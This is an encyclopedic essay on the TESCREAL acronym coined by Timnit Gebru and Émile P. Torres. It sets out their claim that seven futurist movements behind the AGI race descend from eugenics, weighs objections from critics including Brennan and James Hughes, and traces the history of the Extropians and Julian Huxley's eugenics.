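# TESCREAL and the critique of AI safety's ideological roots

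## What TESCREAL stands for and where the term came from

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023. They argue that the seven form a single "bundle" of ideologies that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence and descends from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

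Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system meant to match or exceed people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to Gebru and Torres's work, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People from several of the seven movements did much to found the field of AI safety, so a critique of the movements also concerns the field.

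### The seven movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, claiming that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and an organised movement followed in the late 1980s. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay criticising the label, lists indefinitely long lives, echolocation and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's among the enhancements transhumanists hope for. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) gives a similar list, so the two sides hardly disagree about what transhumanists want. Torres uses the usual term for the resulting beings, "posthumans", meaning descendants or creations of humanity whose capacities far exceed those of anyone now alive.

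Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. It took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s around Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy and refers to a system's intelligence, order and capacity for improvement. Extropians held that it could grow without limit if free people and free markets, rather than governments, steered the future. The movement has mostly been absorbed by its successors, but Torres keeps the first E in TESCREAL because they inherited its values.

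Singularitarians expect the Singularity, a moment when technology advances faster than people can comprehend. The cause is usually said to be an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system becomes good enough to improve itself, the improved version improves itself again, and machines soon far surpass their makers. Globaia dates the word to 1991. The idea gained its following through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and expects the event in 2045.

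Gebru and Torres use "Cosmism" in its modern sense, which dates from Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010. Goertzel, an AI researcher who had earlier popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", predicted that humans would merge with technology, copy their minds into computers, spread to the stars and learn to engineer spacetime. An older Russian Cosmism goes back to the nineteenth century.

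Rationalism here means a community, which has little to do with the philosophical doctrine of that name. It formed around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members believe that human reasoning is full of biases that training can correct. Torres's favourite illustration is Yudkowsky's thought experiment about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to feel a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. Yudkowsky chose the torture as the lesser evil because the tiny harms add up to more. Torres finds this absurd, but the same result follows from any ethics that adds up small harms without limit, and utilitarians had encountered the problem long before LessWrong.

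Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its best-known founder, the philosopher William MacAskill, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, in 2011 according to Globaia. The EA claim that drew the most attention was "earning to give", the idea that a person may do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating the salary than by working for a charity. Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud over his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went to work on Wall Street after MacAskill put that argument to him.

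Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. Its adherents began using the name in 2017, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked out much of the reasoning years earlier. He estimated that the future could hold 10<sup>58</sup> people if they spread through space and live as digital minds. By his reasoning, even a tiny change in their chances of existing would outweigh almost anything that happens today. Torres usually describes longtermism in this strong form, in which the value of an action depends almost entirely on its far-future effects. Someone can accept the weaker definition, and worry about how nuclear waste or pandemics will affect later generations, without accepting the strong form.

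### Two waves of eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenics began with Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist and Charles Darwin's cousin, and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to improve human heredity by influencing who had children. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with traits they prized to have more children, and "negative" eugenics stopped people they judged unfit from having any. Both approaches needed many generations to work.

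Second-wave eugenics is Gebru and Torres's term for improving humans through genetic engineering and other technology, which has been promoted since the 1990s and could change people within a single generation. Torres places transhumanism in this second wave, as a version of "liberal eugenics", the view that parents, not the state, may choose their children's genetic traits. The advocates say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. Because the word "eugenics" then covers both a state that sterilises its citizens and a couple who choose among embryos, a reader may judge one case by the other. Whether that is fair depends on what the two cases have in common.

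### The two authors

Gebru came to the subject from the AI industry, having co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. That year, according to Time, she refused a demand to take her name off a paper on the biases of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies, among other things, the poorly paid workers AI companies rely on.

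Gebru explained her interest in the movements at *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live Truthdig event that she and Torres gave on 28 July 2023. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference had told her that work on AI was the most important thing anyone could do, because so many people might live in the future that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence justified it. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and at the time she could ignore it. Later, she said, people with such views became prominent among the field's funders and in its largest companies, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her job.

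Torres worked on existential risk as a committed longtermist from before the word "longtermism" existed, and has since written a history of Western thought about human extinction. They gave three reasons for leaving. First, they began to read scholars who were not white men, and came to see the technological utopia as impoverished. Second, they studied population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. Third, they read about utopian movements that turned violent, and recognised in longtermism the same combination of a perfect future and a morality in which ends justify means. As a former insider, Torres is a good source on who knew whom, but a less certain one on what the others believed. Torres concedes that, while a member, they were "a bit oblivious" to the racism and other prejudice that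 they now find throughout the community.

### From a draft to a journal article

The acronym began as a way to save words. Gebru and Torres were drafting a paper about ideology in AI, and almost everyone they discussed needed several labels. Bostrom needed the most. He was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, was a close colleague of Goertzel's, ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped found longtermism. Torres proposed taking the initials of the seven movements in roughly the order they appeared. In the June essay, Torres therefore writes "I coined the term", while DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page of material on the subject, credits both Gebru and Torres.

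The word was in use well before the paper was published. In January 2023 Torres began a series of articles for the online magazine Truthdig, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, with an essay on Bostrom and longtermism. The last instalment, on the acronym, came out on 15 June. By then Gebru was often using "TESCREAL" on social media, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence* did not appear until April 2024, in the online journal *First Monday*, so for ten months most readers knew its thesis from essays, posts and talks.

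Torres's popular essay in Truthdig defines "TESCREAList" too loosely for scholarly use. It first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. These definitions cover very different groups. A doctor who donates to malaria charities through an effective altruist fund and enjoys reading LessWrong meets the second definition but not the first.

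Torres has also strengthened the causal claim. In 2023 they called the ideologies "a central reason" for the pursuit of AGI, but granted that Microsoft and Google wanted profit. The summary of Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, does not mention profit. It describes a "movement" that dates to the early 1990s, with roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism, and states that the race for AGI arose to fulfil the movement's utopian mission.

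### The argument of the *First Monday* paper

Gebru and Torres begin by asking, "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three kinds of source that they use to answer it: writings by leading figures in the effort to build AGI, investigative reporting about projects and the money that passes between organisations, and scholarly histories of eugenics, transhumanism and related movements. A manifesto is good evidence of what its writer wanted, and a funding record is good evidence of who could act on such wishes. More evidence is needed to show that those wishes, rather than the prospect of revenue or the fear of a rival, produced the investment.

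They present the TESCREAL bundle as the prime example of the second wave of eugenics and attribute four properties to it.

One reason for grouping the seven movements is that they share origins and members. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven are closely connected to transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists developed. The communities also overlap today: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk are each linked to several of the movements. Whether this makes the seven a single movement is open to dispute, and Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the "REAL" part of the acronym "does not have to be transhumanist". She saw an urge to maximise some quantity of value in all seven.

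Gebru and Torres also find a shared eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate, with a heaven and a hell. In this doctrine, an AGI with the right values could solve every problem and take over "paradise-engineering", while an AGI with the wrong values would by default bring doom. Gebru and Torres observe that the people who warn of this doom often believe the potential benefits are worth the risk.

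Their most serious charge concerns discriminatory attitudes. They quote offensive statements by prominent members and point to support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. They also trace the community's preoccupation with IQ to first-wave eugenicists. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, the thinking behind AGI has its roots in eugenics and, "as a result", racism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build it. Eugenicist roots and present-day prejudice are not enough to establish this link, because such attitudes are also common in many places without transhumanists. The case depends on showing that people passed these attitudes down through the movement.

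The remaining property is influence. Jaiswal lists Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin among the bundle's rich adherents and sympathisers. They and others have put tens of billions of dollars into it. Their aims for AI differ. Tallinn co-founded two institutes that study existential risks, while Andreessen thinks the chance of disaster is very low and calls developing AI a moral obligation. Gebru and Torres reply that the two camps share a vision of the future and disagree about how likely they are to reach it.

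The second half of the paper concerns four harms that Gebru and Torres attribute to the race for AGI:

- Companies build unscoped systems. A product that claims to do any task has no stated limits, and without limits engineers cannot design tests to establish what it is safe to use for.
- The systems consume vast resources. Besides the environmental cost, the training datasets are so large that developers are less likely to document or understand them. Gebru and Torres argue that marginalised groups suffer most from both the pollution and the faulty outputs.
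- Companies evade accountability. When they describe AI as akin to a human being, they draw attention away from their own exploitative and deceptive practices. At the Truthdig event Gebru gave the example of Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said that five months of the work had left him in a mental state that cost him his family.
- Companies co-opt the language of safety. By presenting AGI as a danger to humanity, a firm can call itself an AI safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power.

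Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build a system for everything and instead build well-scoped systems, each with a stated task and limits that people can test it against.

The harms could occur without the ideology. A company that cared only about its share price could train the same model on the same undocumented data and pay the same contractors to clean up its output. Evidence of the harms therefore counts against how companies build AI, but it supports the bundle thesis only if the ideology explains why they build it that way. The charge about safety language is the most closely tied to the ideology, because the talk of existential risk it describes did come out of these movements.

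Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI may not notice their closeness to TESCREAL communities, and that not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to these worldviews. They claim that the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI. This thesis is harder to refute by asking engineers what they believe, because a laboratory's founders could have taken its money and goals from these movements even if most of its staff had never heard of Extropianism. Testing it requires evidence about founders and funders, including what they would have done without these beliefs.

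### Four questions about the critique

A reader can accept parts of this argument and reject others, because it raises questions with largely independent answers. Did modern transhumanism descend from first-wave eugenics through identifiable people and texts? Are the seven movements close enough that evidence about one counts against the rest? Do the people and companies concerned now behave as Gebru and Torres describe?

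The fourth question is whether any of this bears on the truth of claims about AI risk. A belief may have disreputable origins and still be correct. To dismiss the fear of AGI because of its history, a critic needs what philosophers call a debunking argument, which holds that the causes of a belief have no connection with whether it is true.

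## The Extropians and the question of a single movement

The best evidence that the seven movements belong together comes from a small circle in California. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, and his fellow student Tom Bell published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. The magazine covered life extension, intelligent machines, space settlement and free markets. They later founded the Extropy Institute, and from 1991 the magazine's readers argued on an email list. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson took part, and all three later shaped the debate about the dangers of AI.

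More set out what the group stood for in *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. In the early 1990s the principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for arrangements, such as markets, that arise without planning. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes the movement as libertarian, with Ayn Rand on its reading list. That description fits the early versions best. In 1998 More replaced spontaneous order with the "open society", Karl Popper's term for a society that tolerates criticism and can correct its mistakes, which people well to the left of Rand could accept.

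### From the mailing list to AI safety

Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he gave up this assumption, and the institute turned to working out how to give an AI goals that would be safe for people.

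From 2006 Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog backed by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford the year before. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong in 2009. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to readers who had never heard of the Extropians.

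The steps in this line are short, and the same few people took most of them, so historians don't have to infer influence from similarities between texts written decades apart. But the Extropians' influence also ran in other directions. Hanson proposed "idea futures" in *Extropy*, an early form of prediction market in which people bet on scientific questions. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who wrote for the magazine about digital cash, later received the first bitcoin payment. A historian could use the same method to trace part of bitcoin's ancestry to the Extropians, although the TESCREAL acronym doesn't include bitcoin.

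AI safety also has sources unconnected to the Extropians. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and added that it would go well only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner. Some of the researchers knew Yudkowsky's circle well, but none of the problems in the paper depends on a posthuman future.

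Yudkowsky kept the Extropians' expectation that superhuman AI was coming but gave up their confidence about the result. More asked Extropians to be optimists about technology, while Yudkowsky came to believe that such an AI would probably kill everyone.

### The Californian ideology

In 1995 the London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published "The Californian Ideology", an essay on the culture in which the Extropians flourished. They wanted to explain how San Francisco's counterculture and Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs had come to share a creed, even though the hippies had despised business. They argued that both groups distrusted the state and expected information technology to set the individual free. The New Left's dream of electronic communities and the New Right's dream of an unregulated market could therefore appear together in *Wired* magazine.

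Barbrook and Cameron argued that the creed survived because its believers kept quiet about public money. The US government had paid for much of early computing and the beginnings of the internet, and military contracts had helped build Silicon Valley. The believers were equally quiet about race and class. Barbrook and Cameron compared them to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while he owned slaves, and pointed to the poorly paid workers, many of them not white, on whom California's prosperity depended. They called the Extropians a "cult" whose members dreamed of leaving their bodies to become living machines, and saw the posthuman as a fantasy of people who already had every other privilege.

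Some of this fits AI safety. Many of its institutions grew up around San Francisco Bay, funded by private fortunes from the technology industry. Its researchers have written much more about future superintelligence than about the contractors who filter a chatbot's outputs, the neglect Gebru complains of. The young Yudkowsky also fits what *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an academic article on transhumanist thought, calls the "up wing". Up-wingers see technology as a way out of political and ethical conflict, and a superintelligence that discovers what is right and does it would be the purest example. They think that greater intelligence, in machines or in enhanced people, will solve all other problems, so the argument between left and right no longer matters.

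On the role of the state, though, AI safety has moved a long way from the Californian ideology. Yudkowsky now wants governments to sign a treaty to stop research that companies are eager to do. In 2024 AI safety groups supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Much of Silicon Valley fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Barbrook and Cameron's thesis fits the bill's opponents far better than its supporters. A defender of the thesis could reply that these groups want state control over one technology and say little about who owns the industry. That may be a good criticism from the left, but it doesn't show that the groups are libertarian.

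### Common ancestors

Calling the seven movements a bundle can mean that they share origins, members or beliefs. Critics and defenders often conflate these claims, though evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Common ancestry is easiest to show for the first four letters. In the Truthdig essay that set out the acronym, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of it. Rationalism then descends from the Extropian list through Yudkowsky, as does longtermism in part through Bostrom. The dates are a small problem for cosmism, because Goertzel published his manifesto in 2010, a year after LessWrong opened. Modern Cosmism, as Gebru and Torres define it, is therefore a relative of Rationalism rather than its ancestor.

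Effective altruism fits least well into an Extropian lineage. *Against TESCREALISM*, an essay on an effective altruist's blog, traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972, sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to people in poor ones. The movement has two lines of descent, and the charge of Extropian ancestry applies to only one of them. An effective altruist who works on AI probably owes something to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but one who buys malaria nets owes nothing to Max More.

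*Against TESCREALISM* also argues against treating ideological descent as transitive. In its account of Torres's reasoning, a eugenicist first used the word "transhumanism", transhumanists later mixed with other groups, and eugenics spread to those groups like a virus. By that logic, it argues, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. This is a fair answer to guilt by association, but it has less force against the history of the list, where the same people kept pursuing their own questions as they moved from one organisation to the next.

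### Common members

Yudkowsky and Bostrom can each claim several of the seven labels, and Torres easily finds other people who can too. Yet *Against TESCREALISM* says that its author doesn't know what about half of the seven movements are, and that most effective altruists the author knows don't either. Both observations are probably correct. The founders of small movements tend to know one another, but someone who joins one twenty years later may never hear of the others.

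A list of prominent people with several affiliations is weak evidence of how far the memberships overlap, because anyone who looks for people who connect two movements will find some and leave out the many who belong to only one. To measure the overlap, a researcher would need to know what share of each movement's members also belong to another.

Joint membership can also hide a disagreement. Goertzel served as research director of the Singularity Institute in the late 2000s. In 2010, the year of his Cosmist manifesto, he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without special safeguards would very likely destroy humanity. His affiliations connect Cosmism to AI safety, although he thought the central claim of AI safety was wrong.

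Surveys could help here, but the survey evidence cited in this dispute is thin. *Against TESCREALISM* puts 72% of effective altruists on the political left or centre-left, without giving the survey's date or number of respondents. Polls of such communities usually recruit volunteers through the movement's own websites, so they reach committed members more easily than people who donated once. The figure counts against the idea that effective altruists are mostly market libertarians, but someone on the centre-left can still expect AGI within ten years and look forward to digital descendants.

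R. U. Sirius, who edited the Californian cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and has long moved among transhumanists, asked Torres in an interview for the magazine *Mindplex* whether many people really accept the whole bundle. He wrote that his own attitude to people who take their transhumanism too seriously had always been "are you for real?" He planned to poll *Mindplex* readers and veterans of transhumanist culture on the same point. Such a poll might reveal a good deal about transhumanists and Extropians, but it would miss most effective altruists, whose place in the bundle is most disputed. A better survey would ask members of all seven movements the same questions about AI, posthumans and the far future, and would include casual members.

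### Common beliefs

The table compares the movements on four beliefs. "Core" means the movement's founding texts or usual definition include the belief, "common" means leading figures hold it but a member need not, and "open" means the movement has no settled view. The entries are judgements about texts and prominent people and do not measure what ordinary members think.

| Movement | AGI soon | Posthuman future desirable | Far future dominates ethics | Market libertarianism |
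|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Common | Core | Open | Open |
| Extropianism | Common | Core | Open | Core until 1998 |
| Singularitarianism | Core | Common | Open | Open |
| Cosmism | Common | Core | Open | Open |
| Rationalism | Common | Common | Open | Open |
| Effective altruism | Common | Open | Common | Open |
| Longtermism | Common | Common | Core in its strong form | Open |

The movements agree most about what technology will do and least about politics and ethics. All seven expect AGI, but that expectation no longer identifies them well. In 1995, a person who expected human-level AI within a few decades had quite possibly read *Extropy*, whereas today many engineers and investors expect it without having heard of any of these movements. The hope for a posthuman future is more distinctive, and it supports Torres's view of transhumanism as the backbone, at least for the first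 four movements in the acronym. Only longtermism makes the far future central to ethics by definition, and only Extropianism ever adopted the free market as a principle.

People who share a concern for the far future can still hope for opposite things. Gebru and Torres attribute to the bundle a heaven in which digital minds fill the universe. *Against TESCREALISM* offers Brian Tomasik as a counterexample. Tomasik, an effective altruist writer whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering, opposes creating digital consciousness and colonising space because he fears how much suffering they could bring. He thinks on the same scale as Bostrom but wants to avoid something close to the future Bostrom hopes for.

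The same essay argues that the whole method proves too much. Opponents of democracy sometimes group it with fascism and communism as "Demotism", the rule of the people, and then blame democracies for the crimes of dictatorships. A critic who is free to choose which ideas to group together can make any idea look bad this way. But Gebru and Torres had grounds for their grouping, because several founders of these movements shared a mailing list, a blog and a set of offices, whereas democrats and fascists fought a world war. Torres also groups the seven because of their influence, and here the essay's objection is stronger. Democratic politics are influential in Silicon Valley too, but nobody includes them in the acronym for that reason.

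Brennan has a better argument, because it begins by granting what is right in the bundle thesis. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be to blame for deaths it could have prevented. They can have this argument only because they agree about so much else. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI will strongly shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. A reader who knows nothing of transhumanism can miss these assumptions in either man's writing, and Brennan thinks the label is useful when it reveals them.

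Brennan draws an analogy with American politics. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on hardly anything, yet a medieval peasant would notice that both want citizens to elect their leaders, to be free to criticise them and to live under the same laws. A guide could rightly tell the peasant that this is called "liberal democracy", but would be wrong to add that the two parties therefore have the same programme. Brennan thinks Torres makes this mistake by treating the premises of a conversation as an ideology held by everyone who takes part. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but dismiss transhumanism.

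Brennan also describes how members of these communities pick and choose among ideas. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow a line of argument past some point even if they cannot say exactly what is wrong with it. One person accepts the case for AI risk but denies that a world with more, worse-off people could be better than a world with fewer, better-off ones. Another works to prevent engineered pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. If members stop at so many different points, a critic cannot infer someone's beliefs from the fact that they once accepted some of the arguments.

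The comparison with liberal democracy also partly supports Torres. A monarchist who rejects elections can object to Republicans and Democrats alike without addressing their tax plans separately. Similarly, someone who thinks that humanity's descendants should not spread through space disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, and can reasonably criticize them together, along with anyone else who shares their premises. But each man is responsible only for his own actions, such as what Andreessen does with his money or what Yudkowsky proposes in a treaty.

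Torres has not always kept to that limit. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, published in Truthdig in 2023, they write that "the TESCREAL movement has become immensely powerful" and that it is "infiltrating" foreign policy circles and the United Nations. This treats the bundle as one actor with a single pool of money. If some of its backers' money funds faster AI development and some funds campaigns to slow it down, the combined total overstates what anyone can do with that money.

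### The objection from left-wing transhumanists

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the acronym from the left, which the Californian ideology would not lead one to expect. Hughes, a sociologist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom founded in 2004, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. Their reply to Gebru and Torres is titled *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They also appeared on an episode of the left-wing podcast Bungacast, *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), where the topics included what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative to it might be.

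Hughes had long been working on that alternative. Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a hostile blog post, quotes him on "technoprogressivism", his name for left-of-centre transhumanism and techno-optimism. Many technoprogressives support a basic income and an end to compulsory work, and Hughes traces these policies to Condorcet, Thomas Paine and the utopian socialists, anarchists and Marxists. He says automation can free people from labour, but they must act collectively to make sure it does. The post mocks this as a "presumably more progressive Robot Cult", so the complaint that transhumanism resembles a religion is at least fourteen years older than the acronym.

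People like Hughes are a real problem for anyone who treats market libertarianism as part of TESCREAL. Iain M. Banks, a socialist, wrote a series of novels about the Culture, a society without money or rulers in which benevolent machines run things and people redesign their bodies at will. Elon Musk admires the books. Banks and Musk can want much the same technology but disagree about who should own it, and a label that covers them both hides that disagreement, which is what a socialist would most want to discuss. But Hughes is not a counterexample to the rest of the thesis, because he is still a transhumanist and wants the enhancements that other transhumanists want. His politics show that the movement has a left wing, which Gebru and Torres could accept without giving up their claim about its origins.

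The charge of conspiracy theory is harder to sustain, because a conspiracy theory needs a secret plan and most of Torres's evidence is public affiliations, published essays and acknowledged grants. Still, a word like "infiltrating" invites the charge because it makes ordinary lobbying sound covert. Brennan observes that every social movement works with governments, raises money and talks to journalists.

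### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres replied to the complaint about scope in a "TESCREAL FAQ", which answers an imagined effective altruist who does not identify with the movement. Torres denies ever claiming that all effective altruists are TESCREALists. Some effective altruists do not care about AGI or longtermism and work only on global poverty or animal welfare, and Torres says they "would not count as TESCREALists".

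This restriction is sensible, and it excludes the malaria donor who qualified under Torres's loose 2023 definition. But if a large part of effective altruism falls outside the bundle, critics have to subtract that part before citing the movement's size, wealth or membership as a measure of the bundle's power.

The FAQ's example is easy to classify, because someone who ignores both AGI and the far future has little in common with the rest of the bundle. Brennan's effective altruist is harder. This person believes advanced AI is dangerous but does not want to become posthuman or fill the galaxy with digital minds. They are a TESCREAList under the loose definition, which requires a link to only two of the movements, but not under the stricter one. The stricter definition also excludes an AI safety researcher who simply does not want a machine to kill people alive today.

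## Julian Huxley's eugenics and what an idea's origin proves

Much of the case that the seven movements descend from eugenics depends on Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism". He was the brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley and the first director-general of UNESCO, and he held office in the British Eugenics Society for much of his adult life. Nobody disputes these facts, but people disagree about how much the later transhumanist movement took from him and what would follow if it took a great deal.

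### Galton's programme and the sterilisation laws

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton argued that talent runs in families. He had collected the pedigrees of eminent judges, statesmen and scientists, and found that they had far more eminent relatives than would be expected by chance. He played down the role of the money, schooling and introductions that such families also gave their sons. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He hoped above all that gifted people would marry young and have many children, and he wanted them to feel this as a sacred duty. According to *Christianity and Eugenics*, a history of religion in the British and American eugenics societies, he thought any sentiment strong enough to bind people to their duty could count as a religion.

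Lawmakers were more interested in stopping births. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other American states followed. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. Under the state laws, doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people, roughly a third of them in California. Swedish doctors sterilised about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975, some with free consent and many under pressure. Germany's law of July 1933 led to about 400,000 sterilisations. The usual targets were people in asylums and people whom officials classed as "feebleminded", a label that could be applied to a woman just for having a child outside marriage.

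Britain never legalised eugenic sterilisation. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) cites opposition from Catholics and from a united labour movement, whose members saw that eugenicists had the urban poor in mind.

### Huxley in the Eugenics Society

Huxley became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. In the 1920s he wanted the state to segregate and sterilise people classed as feebleminded. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but dropped the plan because of doubts about its legality. Two years later, in a book written with H. G. Wells, he suggested that people it called "unteachable" could be bribed or persuaded to accept sterilisation. Huxley said no responsible person would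 propose compulsion, but someone in an institution, or poor enough to need the bribe, may not be free to refuse the operation.

The Eugenics Society twice invited Huxley to give its Galton Lecture. In 1936 he used the lecture to attack the class bias of older eugenicists. He said poor people were shorter than rich people because of how they lived, not their genes, and he called for better diets, exercise and equal schooling. According to Dunér, Huxley reasoned that if everyone grew up in similar conditions, the remaining differences would be hereditary, and a properly scientific eugenics could begin to work on them. In his 1962 lecture, Huxley recommended that couples use sperm from donors chosen for their outstanding qualities.

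Huxley published his best-known statement of transhumanism, the five-page essay *Transhumanism*, in 1957, between the two lectures (*Ethics in Progress* reprinted it in 2015). The word "eugenics" never appears in it. Most of the essay concerns abilities that ordinary people have but never develop, and a reader who knew nothing about Huxley could take it for a tract on education. He thought that with the right teaching people could learn to enjoy mathematics and music, and perhaps even learn a technique for mystical ecstasy, as they might for tennis. He also called ugly towns immoral. In the one passage that sounds eugenic, he asks for "quality of people, not mere quantity", but even there he goes on to call for a policy to slow population growth.

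Huxley's other writings connect eugenics and transhumanism more firmly. In a 1946 pamphlet on UNESCO's purpose, he admitted that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for the time being, but hoped that people would come to find it thinkable. In the 1936 lecture, he had predicted that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future". Dunér quotes a private note of 11 February 1951 in which Huxley reused that phrase while trying out a name for his new creed, asking, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He believed that humanity should take charge of its own evolution, and he saw selective breeding as one of several ways to do it.

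In 1935 Huxley and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon published *We Europeans*, which attacked Nazi racial theory. They argued that no pure races existed in Europe, that mixing between peoples had been beneficial, and that scientists should replace the word "race" with "ethnic group" when writing about humans. The book makes it hard to treat Huxley as a precursor of the Nazis. But he had published racist remarks about Black Americans in 1924, and in 1936 he still thought that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament.

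Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) found in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that early geneticists were far from unanimous about eugenics. Some were keen eugenicists, but others who knew the same science as Huxley openly opposed the movement or kept out of it. His defenders therefore can't say that every biologist of the time agreed with him.

### Haldane, Bernal and the eugenic left

Two of Huxley's contemporaries came closer than he did to what transhumanists now hope for. One was the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who gave a lecture in Cambridge in 1923, published as *Daedalus*, that included an imagined essay by a student 150 years later. The student writes that most British children now develop outside the womb, a process Haldane called "ectogenesis", and that only a small, superior group of men and women become the parents of the next generation. Without ectogenesis, the student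 adds, civilisation would have collapsed because the less desirable people were having more children. Haldane also mocked the eugenicists of his day and their plans to have officials choose people's partners.

The physicist J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined surgeons moving a living brain into a machine and connecting it to other brains, with the resulting beings living in hollow globes in space. He wrote that eugenics could breed healthy and beautiful people, but that changing the species itself would require altering the germ cells or the body directly.

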